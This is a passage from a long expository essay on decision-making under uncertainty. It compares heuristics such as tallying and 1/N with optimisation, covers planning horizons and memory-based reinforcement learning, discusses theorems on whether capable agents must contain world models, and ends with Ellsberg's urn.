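The shared average is wrong by 1 kilogram for each can no matter how long the robot collects data, but it uses twice as many records, so it varies less and is the better method for the first 18 days. Regression is like the robot that treats each can separately, because it estimates many quantities and each estimate picks up some of the random variation in the sample.

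*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reports the same reversal in one of the original 20 datasets, on the prices of 22 houses. Take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons between houses, but regression won when they learned from 100.

Ignoring information helps only if the ignored differences are small compared with the noise. If the cans received 4 and 18 kilograms a day, the shared average would do worse after a single day of records. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, early studies found that tallying does well when the cues predict the outcome only moderately, when there are at most ten cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. They say the useful question is which environments suit which rule. But answering it for a new environment requires at least a rough idea of how uncertain that environment is.

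### Splitting money equally

The best-known test of a simple rule for making decisions, rather than guesses, comes from investment. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best combination of average return and risk. His method requires each asset's mean return, variance, and covariance with every other asset, which is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule uses none of these numbers because it puts an equal share of the money into each of the N assets.

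DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. They tested each model on months outside the data used for its estimates. They measured return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would value equally, and the amount of trading required. No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures.

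DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, an earlier draft, explain the problem with two assets that both have a true mean return of 8% and a volatility, or standard deviation, of 20%. Their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Suppose the investor estimates the first mean as 9% instead. With equal volatilities, the optimal holdings are proportional to

- first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
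- second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Once the weights are scaled to add up to 100%, the investor should hold 635% of their wealth in the first asset, paid for by borrowing and selling 535% worth of the second. The portfolio's true average return is still 8%, but its volatility rises from about 20% to about 26%. An error of this size is ordinary, because with ten years of data the estimated difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

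For portfolios with parameters typical of the US stock market, the basic optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Several of the 14 models used Bayesian priors or other methods designed to allow for estimation error, and in simulations these also needed very long records. The result is therefore evidence against some explicit models of uncertainty as well as against planning on a best estimate. Still, DeMiguel and colleagues recommend 1/N as a benchmark rather than as a way to invest. They expect optimisation to beat 1/N when the data are plentiful, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split.

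Kritzman, Page and Turkington first replied to the studies favouring 1/N in 2010, and they restate their reply in *In Defense of Optimization* (2025). They blame the inputs rather than the optimiser, because those studies forecast returns by extrapolating from the previous five years. An investor who does this may expect cash to beat shares because it did so recently. In 2010 they built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets, using longer records or simple, plausible assumptions about returns, and the optimised portfolios usually did better than 1/N. Even portfolios that ignored expected returns and only minimised risk did better. DeMiguel and colleagues had also tested a portfolio of that kind. It had the best ratio of return to risk among their models, but its advantage over 1/N was not statistically significant in any dataset.

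Both groups think that poor estimates of expected returns are the main problem, so they disagree mostly about whether investors have better ones. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, by Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, finds that even modest forecasting ability makes optimisation worthwhile, and that an investor who has it gains from considering more assets. Collins points out in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that Gigerenzer himself has acknowledged, in a footnote, that the conditions favouring 1/N are still debated.

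A compromise is to optimise over fewer assets. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, calculate how many to include by weighing the opportunities that more assets bring against the additional quantities the investor must estimate. The same methods did better with this smaller number of assets than with all of them. The investor ignores information, as Gigerenzer recommends, but uses a model of estimation error to decide how much to ignore.

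### Looking less far ahead

A planner can also ignore the distant future. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a Markov decision process from data and then plan as if the estimate were correct. A planner that weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ looks roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps ahead. They scored every agent with γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps, but let it plan with a smaller γ.

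They proved that γ controls how many policies the data can lead the planner to choose. With γ = 0, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so its estimates of where each action leads cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities. For 10 states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon adds bias but reduces variance, because model errors can lead to fewer different plans.

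If the agent knows the rewards and has n samples of what each action does in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is no more than

(0.99 − γ)R ÷ [0.01 × (1 − γ)] + [2R ÷ (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it disappears when γ = 0.99. The second term comes from errors in the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The formula shows the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing γ. At γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while no policy can earn more than 100R.

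Their experiments are more informative. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, equivalent to looking about three steps ahead instead of 100. They found a similar pattern in a POMDP where the planner had an accurate simulator but time to simulate only a limited number of futures. The best planning depth was always intermediate and increased with the number of simulations.

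These random MDPs probably favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five random states, and rewards are available everywhere, so an agent gains little by looking far ahead. In the earlier maze, the reward is ten correct turns away, so an agent that looks only three steps ahead has no reason to prefer any direction.

The designer does not have to guess the horizon. Jiang and colleagues also chose γ by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and scoring the plan on the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data they tried. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how inaccurate its model is around each state and plans less far ahead where the errors are larger. This agent uses an explicit estimate of its model uncertainty to set the horizon, and it learned good policies significantly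 more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues argue that ignoring information is never the best strategy. In their view, heuristics beat regression because regression gives the data too much weight, and it is better to use all the data but give them less weight.

The two rubbish cans show how. Let the robot predict

shared average + w × (own average − shared average)

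This is the shared average when w = 0 and the can's own average when w = 1. After four days, the best value of w is about 0.18, which gives a total error of 41.3, compared with 41.5 for the shared average. After 18 days, when the two simple methods tie at 38, setting w to 0.5 reduces the error to 37.5. In Bayesian terms, w depends on the robot's prior, which is its assumptions about the cans before it has any data. If the prior rules out any difference between the cans, w is 0 regardless of the data, and if it treats all differences as equally plausible, w is 1.

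Parpart and colleagues proved a similar result for tallying. They started with a regression in which the designer knows whether each cue counts for or against an option, and added a prior that pulls every weight towards zero. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink, but they also become more equal. Only the sign of the total matters when choosing between two houses, so the shrinking itself doesn't affect the choice, and in the limit the method just counts cues. A different prior, which makes the regression ignore overlap between cues, produces take-the-best in the limit.

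They then tested a range of priors on the same 20 datasets used earlier to argue for heuristics. They trained the tallying version on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and averaged its accuracy over 1,000 random splits of the data. A prior of intermediate strength did best for every dataset and training size. The version that leads to take-the-best also did best with a prior of intermediate strength on all 20 datasets. Ordinary regression beat tallying when the designer supplied the direction of each cue. Much of tallying's earlier advantage had come from regression getting some of those directions wrong.

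As Gigerenzer argues, a rule with no stored probabilities can beat a method that weighs all the evidence, and its advantage is greatest when data are scarce. But as advocates of modelling argue, such a rule works because its built-in assumptions roughly fit the environment, and somebody who stated those assumptions and held them less rigidly could do better. A tallying rule, for example, gives every cue the same weight, so no amount of data can correct it when one of the cues is useless.

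The result is less useful to a designer than it sounds, because Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior from its accuracy on the test cases, while a designer has to choose one in advance. Suppose the robot's designer expects the cans to differ from their shared average by about 10 kilograms instead of 1. After four days, w would be 0.96 and the error 44.6, well above the error from using the crude shared average. Cross-validation can help, but it is least reliable when data are scarce, which is also when the prior matters most. Parpart and colleagues add that the intermediate methods may be too hard for a brain to compute, but finding a good heuristic can be intractable too.

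### Catching a liar

In all these tests, the environment does not respond to the agent. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in 2003 that simple rules will fail against intelligent opponents: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another". Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, tested this claim by simulating games in which two players each choose an action once, at the same time.

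Suppose the first player chooses a row and the second a column. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 3 | 9, 1 |
| Bottom | 4, 2 | 3, 0 |

The Level-1 heuristic ignores the opponent's payoffs and treats each column as equally likely. Top then averages 5.5 and Bottom 3.5, so it chooses Top. Dominance-1 first removes any column that is worse for the opponent than some other column in every row, then does the same. This removes Right, which is always worse for the opponent than Left. Bottom then earns 4 and Top 2, so this heuristic chooses Bottom. The Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player could improve on by changing alone, is Bottom and Left.

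Spiliopoulos and Hertwig compared ten policies: random choice, the Nash equilibrium and eight heuristics. They varied the number of actions from 2 to 20, hid up to 80% of the payoffs, and made the players' interests aligned, neutral or conflicting. Players guessed the hidden payoffs from the visible ones. For each of the 969 combinations, every policy played every other in 25,000 random games. The table gives average payoffs, first against all ten policies and then against whichever policy was worst for the player.

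| Policy | All opponents, aligned | All opponents, neutral | All opponents, conflicting | Worst opponent, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.3 | 0.9 | −4.3 | −15.3 |
| Nash equilibrium | 43.1 | 18.7 | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| Highest joint payoff | 44.8 | 20.4 | 3.4 | −9.8 |
| Level-1 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| Dominance-1 | 40.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 | −21.6 |
| MaxMin | 23.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 |

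On average, Level-1 and Dominance-1 did best except when interests were aligned. In neutral and aligned games, they also did best against their worst opponents. Variance is again part of the reason, because a single wrong guess about a hidden payoff can move the equilibrium but has less effect on an average over many payoffs. In conflicting games, hiding only 20% of the payoffs changed the equilibrium player's choice more than 80% of the time.

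The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Nash equilibrium. Many games have an equilibrium only if players randomise between actions, and Spiliopoulos and Hertwig excluded such strategies as too complex for people to compute. In those games, their equilibrium player chose at random. When no payoffs were hidden, this happened in 21% of the smallest conflicting games and 93% of the largest. In games with an equilibrium that did not require randomising, the equilibrium player earned about as much on average as the best heuristics.

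Level-1 still uses a very crude model of agent uncertainty, which assigns equal probability to each of the opponent's actions. At the junction described earlier, a Level-1 driver would expect the other car to yield half the time. Going first would then be worth 5 − 0.5L points on average, compared with 5 for waiting, so the driver would always wait. Two such drivers would never crash, unlike the two planners that each assumed the other would yield.

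Sterelny's objection is strongest in the last column. When interests conflict, Level-1 does worse against its worst opponent than random choice does. A predictable player is easy to exploit, and Level-2, another of the ten policies, is by definition the best reply to Level-1. However, MaxMin, which performs best in this column, is also one of the simplest policies. It picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest and assigns no probabilities to the opponent's actions.

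In conflicting games, MaxMin scores 3.5 points less than Level-1 against the full range of opponents, but 27.3 points more against the worst ones. On these averages, MaxMin is the better choice if the chance of meeting one of the worst opponents is above about 11%. Unlike a practised liar, none of the simulated opponents learned from earlier games, so this chance may rise for a player who meets the same opponent repeatedly.

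## The case for learning behaviour, and whether a learned policy must contain beliefs

A designer can train a neural network to earn high rewards across many varied situations, instead of choosing a simple rule for the agent in advance. Advocates of this approach consider a hand-built model of uncertainty unnecessary. They argue that if ignoring some uncertainty lowers the reward, training will change the network's behaviour, even if nobody has specified that uncertainty. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more generally in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal representation of it.

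### Training a policy with a memory

Full histories and exact beliefs both become impractical in large POMDPs, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) points out. A recurrent neural network compresses the history into a list of numbers m, of fixed length, and updates it at every step:

new m = f(old m, last action, last reward, new observation)

Another part of the network turns m into a probability for each action. Bayes' rule updates a belief in nearly the same way, so the network could use m to hold a belief, but it doesn't have to.

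Recurrent reinforcement learning trains such a network as follows:

1. The network starts with random weights and acts for one episode.
2. The training program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it expected.
3. It adjusts the weights to make the actions that did better than expected more likely. It traces the effect of each weight back through the earlier values of m, so it also changes what the network remembers.
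4. It repeats this for a very large number of episodes and then freezes the weights.

In the two rooms that look alike, a network trained this way could learn to store its last turn and alternate, without being told there were two rooms. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) describes how researchers test for this kind of adaptation. They train one set of weights on many tasks, freeze it, and run the network on new tasks without telling it which task it faces. Since the weights no longer change, any adaptation has to happen in the memory.

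Domain randomization supplies the variety. The designer lists the properties of the simulator that might be wrong, such as the friction of the floor or the delay in a sensor, and gives each one a range. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws new values and hides them from the network. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

max over π of (average over M drawn from P(M) of E[G])

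M is a version of the simulated world, P(M) is the distribution the designer chose, and G is the return in that world.

Suppose the effect b of a heating adjustment is 0.5 in some buildings and 1.5 in others, and a room starts 10 degrees too warm. A controller that assumes the average, b = 1, adjusts by −10 and leaves an error of 5 or −5. If it makes the same assumption again, it leaves an error of 2.5 in either building. A network with memory can learn to compare the first two errors, which reveals b, and remove all the remaining error with its second adjustment. Where b = 0.5, for example, it would adjust by −10 again instead of −5.

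The network never stores the two values of b as a list, but the designer had to write them into the simulator. The designer must still specify P(M), which is an explicit model of uncertainty, even though training replaces the work of solving it. If b is really 2.5, the first adjustment leaves an error of −15, which never followed a first adjustment in training, so the training gives no basis for predicting what the network will do next.

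Oliehoek could accept all this, since he thinks a designer who states a problem as a POMDP can still use a learner that never reconstructs the hidden state. However, he warns against treating the last few observations as the state, which works only in some cases.

For years, recurrent networks trained without a model did worse than algorithms designed for particular kinds of POMDP. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov showed in 2022 that much of the difference came from how researchers had built and tuned the networks. They gave their network separate memories for choosing actions and predicting rewards, and carefully chose the length of its training histories. The network matched or beat the specialised methods on 18 of 21 tasks.

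Researchers have since looked for better ways to train these policies, such as having the network learn from an expert that can see the hidden state in the simulator. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) describes a method in which the network acts for a while, the expert takes over from that point, and the network learns to connect its own history with the expert's actions. This gives the network far more guidance than a reward at the end of an episode. But an expert that can see the tiger has no reason to listen for it, so its actions alone would not teach a network to listen. An agent that copied them before hearing anything would open a door at random. QMDP has the same weakness, because its scores also come from an agent that sees the state.

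More recent theory has found that models have a provable advantage in one task, estimating how well a new policy would perform from the records of an older one. A hospital or a factory may want such an estimate before using a new policy. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, proved that for policies with a memory, methods that do not build a model need an impractical amount of data in several settings. A simple method that first fits a model to the records avoids some of this difficulty. For policies without a memory, earlier work had found model-free methods that need only a moderate amount of data if the records cover the relevant situations. The more a policy relies on its history, the more a designer may need a model to evaluate it, even if training it did not require one.

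### When the training situations run out

Domain randomization relies on a simulator that can produce as many situations as training needs, but the agent often has only a limited number to learn from. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this shortage makes a fully observable task partially observable.

One of their examples is a robot zookeeper that has to take food to the otters. In each zoo where it has trained, the best policy is to go straight to the otters' enclosure. In a new zoo, the robot does not know where the otters are, so it should search. Even if its cameras work perfectly, the robot's ignorance of the new zoo makes the problem partially observable. An agent that had trained there would not need to search.

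Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. It loses 1 point for each wrong answer and keeps seeing the same picture until it answers correctly or has made 20 guesses. They trained a network without a memory on 10,000 pictures. It could learn the correct label for each of these, so it had no reason to prepare a second guess. When it got a new picture wrong, it saw the same picture again and gave the same wrong answer, often until it ran out of guesses. It did better if it guessed at random after its first mistake, and better still if it ruled out the labels it had already tried.

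The effect is large even when the agent is usually right. Suppose only two labels are plausible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always choose the likelier label | 2.0 |
| Flip a coin each time | 1.0 |
| Choose the likelier label 75% of the time | 0.6 |
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.1 |

Always choosing the likelier label fails in only a tenth of cases, but in those cases it fails 20 times. The 75% comes from a formula that Ghosh and colleagues derived for agents without a memory. The best such agent chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is correct, and here the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1. If the game ended after one guess, always choosing the likelier label would be best. Ordinary image recognition allows only one guess, so its designers, unlike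 those of sequential agents, can often ignore the network's uncertainty.

Ghosh and colleagues define an "epistemic POMDP" to describe the general case. Let D be the data from training and P(M | D) the probability of each possible environment given those data. In each episode, the agent faces an environment drawn from P(M | D) without learning which one it is. They prove that the expected return of a policy π in the real environment is equal to its expected return in this POMDP:

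average over M drawn from P(M | D) of J_M(π)

J_M(π) is the expected return of π in environment M. The result follows directly from the definitions, but it identifies what an agent should be good at to cope with new situations. It assumes the real environment came from the prior P(M), which the designer has to supply or approximate.

An agent that treats the most probable environment as the real one can do arbitrarily badly here too. Suppose that at each step it can stay, for 0 points, or switch. Switching earns 1 point in environment A, which has a probability of 0.99, and loses 999 in environment B. With γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of about 100 steps, always switching is the best policy for A but averages −900 points. Flipping a coin averages −450 and staying earns 0. The numbers resemble those of the open stairwell, but here an agent with a memory can switch at the first step and keep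 switching unless it loses, which averages +89. This works because one loss is enough to show that the agent is in B, though an agent that cannot survive a loss of 999 should still stay.

They also prove that the best action may not be optimal in any of the possible environments. Listening in the tiger problem is an example. A designer therefore cannot always find the best policy by training an expert for each possible environment and choosing among the experts' actions.

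Rewarding the network for acting somewhat randomly, a common training trick, does not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent without a memory has to make ten left-or-right choices to reach a goal, which lies after either ten left turns or ten right turns. After a wrong route it starts again. The best policy is to choose a direction at random once and stick to it, which the agent can do because its position shows how it began. Half of its attempts then succeed. If it deviates 10% of the time at each later choice, only 19% succeed, and if it chooses at random throughout, about one in 1,024 does. The agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain, so it needs some measure of its uncertainty.

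### What memory and disagreement add

Giving the network a memory is not enough if it can use that memory to recognise its training situations. Ghosh and colleagues added a recurrent component to a network that plays Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The component learned to identify which of 200 training levels the agent was in with more than 99% accuracy. But on new levels of the game Maze, the agent averaged 5.3, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 5.1 without that component.

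Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, made the same point with mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. They trained a recurrent policy on 128 of these mazes, which it could identify by bumping into walls. It solved 85% of the training mazes, but on new mazes it did about as well as moving at random. Seven yes-or-no clues can be enough to tell 128 mazes apart, so memorising them can be an easier way to earn rewards than learning to explore.

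The memory in these experiments did track uncertainty, but it was the wrong kind. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. Training across a range of tasks treats that range as a fact about the world, and the agent only has to work out which task it has drawn. In an epistemic POMDP, there is one real environment, and the range of possibilities comes from the agent's limited data. The paper concludes that methods designed for a range of tasks cannot solve an epistemic POMDP without modification.

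LEEP, the method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, approximates the missing uncertainty by training four policies on different subsets of the levels. It gives each action the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The more the policies disagree, the more randomly the agent acts. A penalty during training discourages disagreement where the data do not require it. In the original tests on four games, LEEP scored 6.5 on new Maze levels and 3.7 on new Heist levels, compared with 5.1 and 2.8 for PPO. The differences on the other two games were small.

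Zisselman and colleagues later compared the two methods on all 16 games. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in only three games, the first three in this table.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, training levels | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
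| BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

In the last three games, LEEP scored badly even on the levels it had trained on, so it had not learned to play them. This counts against LEEP as an algorithm more than against the idea of an epistemic POMDP. PPO also lost only about a seventh of its score on new StarPilot levels and less than a tenth on new BossFight levels, so a better treatment of uncertainty could have recovered little.

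Acting at random is a poor way to explore a maze, so Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random actions. Their method trains ten policies to earn rewards and a separate policy, which has a memory, to visit as many different places as possible. When enough of the ten agree, the agent follows them. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a few steps and checks again. This raised the score on new Maze levels to 8.3, meaning it solved 83% of them, and the score on Heist to 7.4. The exploring policy carried over well to new mazes, where its own score was only 1.7% lower than in training, compared with a 38.8% drop for a policy trained to reach the goal.

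The ten policies are a stated set of possible answers, and the agent uses their disagreement to choose its actions. By the definition used here, that is an explicit model of uncertainty, though a crude one with no probabilities for the state of the maze. But on BigFish, where levels differ partly in the colours of the objects, the exploring agent scored only 6.0, while a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features scored 18.5. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that exploring in a new situation can be dangerous if one wrong action leads to disaster.

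### Behaving as if one had beliefs

Even if the designer supplies no model, a successfully trained policy might still amount to one. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result about admissible decision rules, now called the complete class theorem. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that if there are finitely many states and rules may randomise, every admissible rule does best on average under some prior over the states.

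Suppose that in the tiger problem the agent hears exactly one sound, for free, and must then open a door.

| Rule | Average if the tiger is on the left | Average if the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door opposite the sound | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Always open the right-hand door | 10 | −100 |
| Always open the left-hand door | −100 | 10 |
| Flip a coin | −45 | −45 |
| Open the door the sound came from | −83.5 | −83.5 |

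The last two rules are inadmissible, because opening the door opposite the sound does better in both columns. Each of the others is the best rule for some prior. If the prior probability that the tiger is on the left is between 0.15 and 0.85, the agent should open the door opposite the sound. Above 0.85 it should always open the right-hand door, because even after one sound from the right, the tiger is still more likely to be on the left.

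The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose two coordinates are its averages in the two columns. Mixing rules at random fills in the area between the points, and the admissible rules lie along its upper right edge. Each point on this edge has a straight line that touches the area there without crossing into it, and its slope gives the relative weight of the two states, which is the prior.

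The theorem describes what an agent does. It does not show that a rational agent must have probabilities, although it is sometimes read that way. A wire from a microphone to a door latch could follow the first rule. That behaviour fits any prior from 0.15 to 0.85, so an observer cannot tell which one the agent "has". The prior may also be badly wrong. An agent that always opens the right-hand door is admissible, even if the tiger is usually behind it. The theorem also requires the list of states and the accuracy of the sounds to be given, and a designer is often unsure about both.

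Other theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, start from rules for consistent preferences instead. An agent that obeys them acts as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this result does not show whether the agent has learned how the world works. An observer might assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, which needs no model of the world.

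When a policy is trained in a simulator, the relevant prior is the distribution of worlds the simulator generates. Training favours the policy with the highest average reward across those worlds, so a perfectly trained policy is optimal for that distribution. Whether the network computes anything like a belief when choosing its actions is a separate question about its internal workings.

### Beliefs inside trained networks

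In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simple prediction and gambling tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. To predict a coin of unknown bias, for instance, an optimal agent that initially considers every bias equally likely needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. After seven heads and three tails, it gives the next head a probability of 8/12. The trained networks behaved almost optimally. The researchers then looked for a mapping between each network's memory and the quantities the optimal agent keeps, and found that the network and the optimal agent could approximately simulate each other.

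Shai and colleagues reported similar evidence in 2024 for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with a few hidden states. A linear formula applied to the networks' internal activity could recover the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to those states. The activity also differed between some beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. However, these networks only predict, and an agent that acts may need less information about the hidden states.

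In 2022, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst studied agents that act in POMDPs. As the agents' recurrent networks learned to estimate the value of actions, their memory came to contain more information about the correct belief over hidden variables that affected the best action, and less about irrelevant ones. Agents whose memory contained more information about the relevant beliefs also tended to perform better.

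Evidence like this needs careful reading because researchers usually train a separate program, called a probe, to find the belief in the network. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. For example, a probe could learn to convert the count in the tiger problem's lead-of-two rule into a perfect belief, but the figure of 0.85 would be in the probe and not in the agent.

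The difference would show if the sounds became accurate only 65% of the time. The counting agent would still open a door at a lead of two, but it would be right about 78% of the time and lose about 15 points per door on average. An agent that stored the accuracy separately could replace 0.85 with 0.65 and wait for a longer lead. Researchers can test for this by altering the supposed belief inside a network and checking whether its actions change to match. A network that passes has something closer to an explicit model than one from which a probe can only read the right number.

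### Theorems that capable agents must contain models

An agent that can cope with many different demands is less able to rely on a counter alone. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, such a regulator acts deterministically, which even a thermostat stuck on one setting does.

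Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result in 2024. They showed that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can keep performing well under a large enough set of changes to parts of its environment. The theorem assumes that the agent learns what has changed, that its decision does not affect the variables it is uncertain about, and that no single policy is best under every change.

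Richens and colleagues varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their theorem covers any agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals nearly as well as the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment.

Suppose an office robot gets through a slippery doorway with probability 0.7 each time it tries. An experimenter asks it either to turn left first and then get through on at most k of the next 100 attempts, or to turn right first and then get through on more than k. The robot cannot affect how often it slips, so its best strategy is to choose the more likely alternative. If it chooses perfectly, it turns right when k is below 70 and left when k is 70 or more. The experimenter can therefore infer the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches,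 without looking inside it.

A robot that chooses less well gives a rougher estimate. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate of a probability P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Even with δ = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.02 if the agent can handle 10,001 sub-goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

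They conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, because training such an agent well enough is equivalent to learning a model. If they are right, a designer who avoids models because they are hard to learn ultimately gains nothing. The conclusion depends on the agent being general. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover a robot trained for a single task.

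The formula also allows a capable agent to be ignorant of rare events. Whether the shortcut is a good idea depends on the 1% chance of falling down the open stairwell. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error in that probability is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still have learned that the route is perfectly safe. To guarantee an error below 0.001, the agent would have to handle about 22,000 sub-goals.

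The experimenter recovers a table of outcome probabilities, which captures outcome uncertainty but not model uncertainty, because it doesn't show how sure the agent is of each entry. Oliehoek asks for more on his home page. He believes that agents need models, but that these will never be perfect in a changing world, so agents must reason about the uncertainty in their own predictions and work to improve them. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

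Their proof also assumes that the agent never randomises, and that the environment is finite, unchanging and fully observable, with every state reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of these conditions. Agents that randomise still reveal the transition probabilities if δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could answer every either-or question by flipping a coin and reveal nothing. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent can be much less general than the original theorem required.

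The extension to partial observability seems to show that an agent must know the world behind its observations, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent has unlimited time to achieve them. It can make one informed choice at the start and then wander at random, since it will eventually pass through the doorway often enough to achieve its goal, possibly without noticing.

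Such an agent needs the transition probabilities to make its first choice, but it never needs a belief about where it is. The theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents contain models of outcomes, but the optimal agent described in its proof ignores all its observations. A deadline could change this because wandering takes time, and Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Which probabilities an agent must learn in less extreme cases is still an open question.

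## The case for decisions that do not rest on precise probabilities

An agent can know that a robot gets through a doorway 70% of the time without knowing whether that figure comes from ten attempts or ten thousand. Most of the methods described so far would use the figure the same way in either case. A POMDP needs a starting belief, a tuned policy needs a simulator that draws wind or demand from some distribution, and domain randomization needs the distribution P(M). Many economists, philosophers and policy analysts agree with Oliehoek that decision makers should model their uncertainty, but think people often know too little to choose a single distribution. They work with a set of distributions or a list of possible futures with no probabilities assigned.

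### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, but that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) illustrates the difference with two coins. One person has tossed a coin 1,000 times and is satisfied that it is fair. Another is about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Both might give heads a probability of ½, but only the first has evidence for it. The second could reasonably regard every probability from 0 to 1 as possible.

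Savage's theory of consistent preferences requires people to act on precise probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a set of bets in which most people do not do this. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet names one or more colours and pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is one of them.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
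|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red more probable. Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances by the same amount, so that person should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people given the chance to reconsider these choices did not reverse them.

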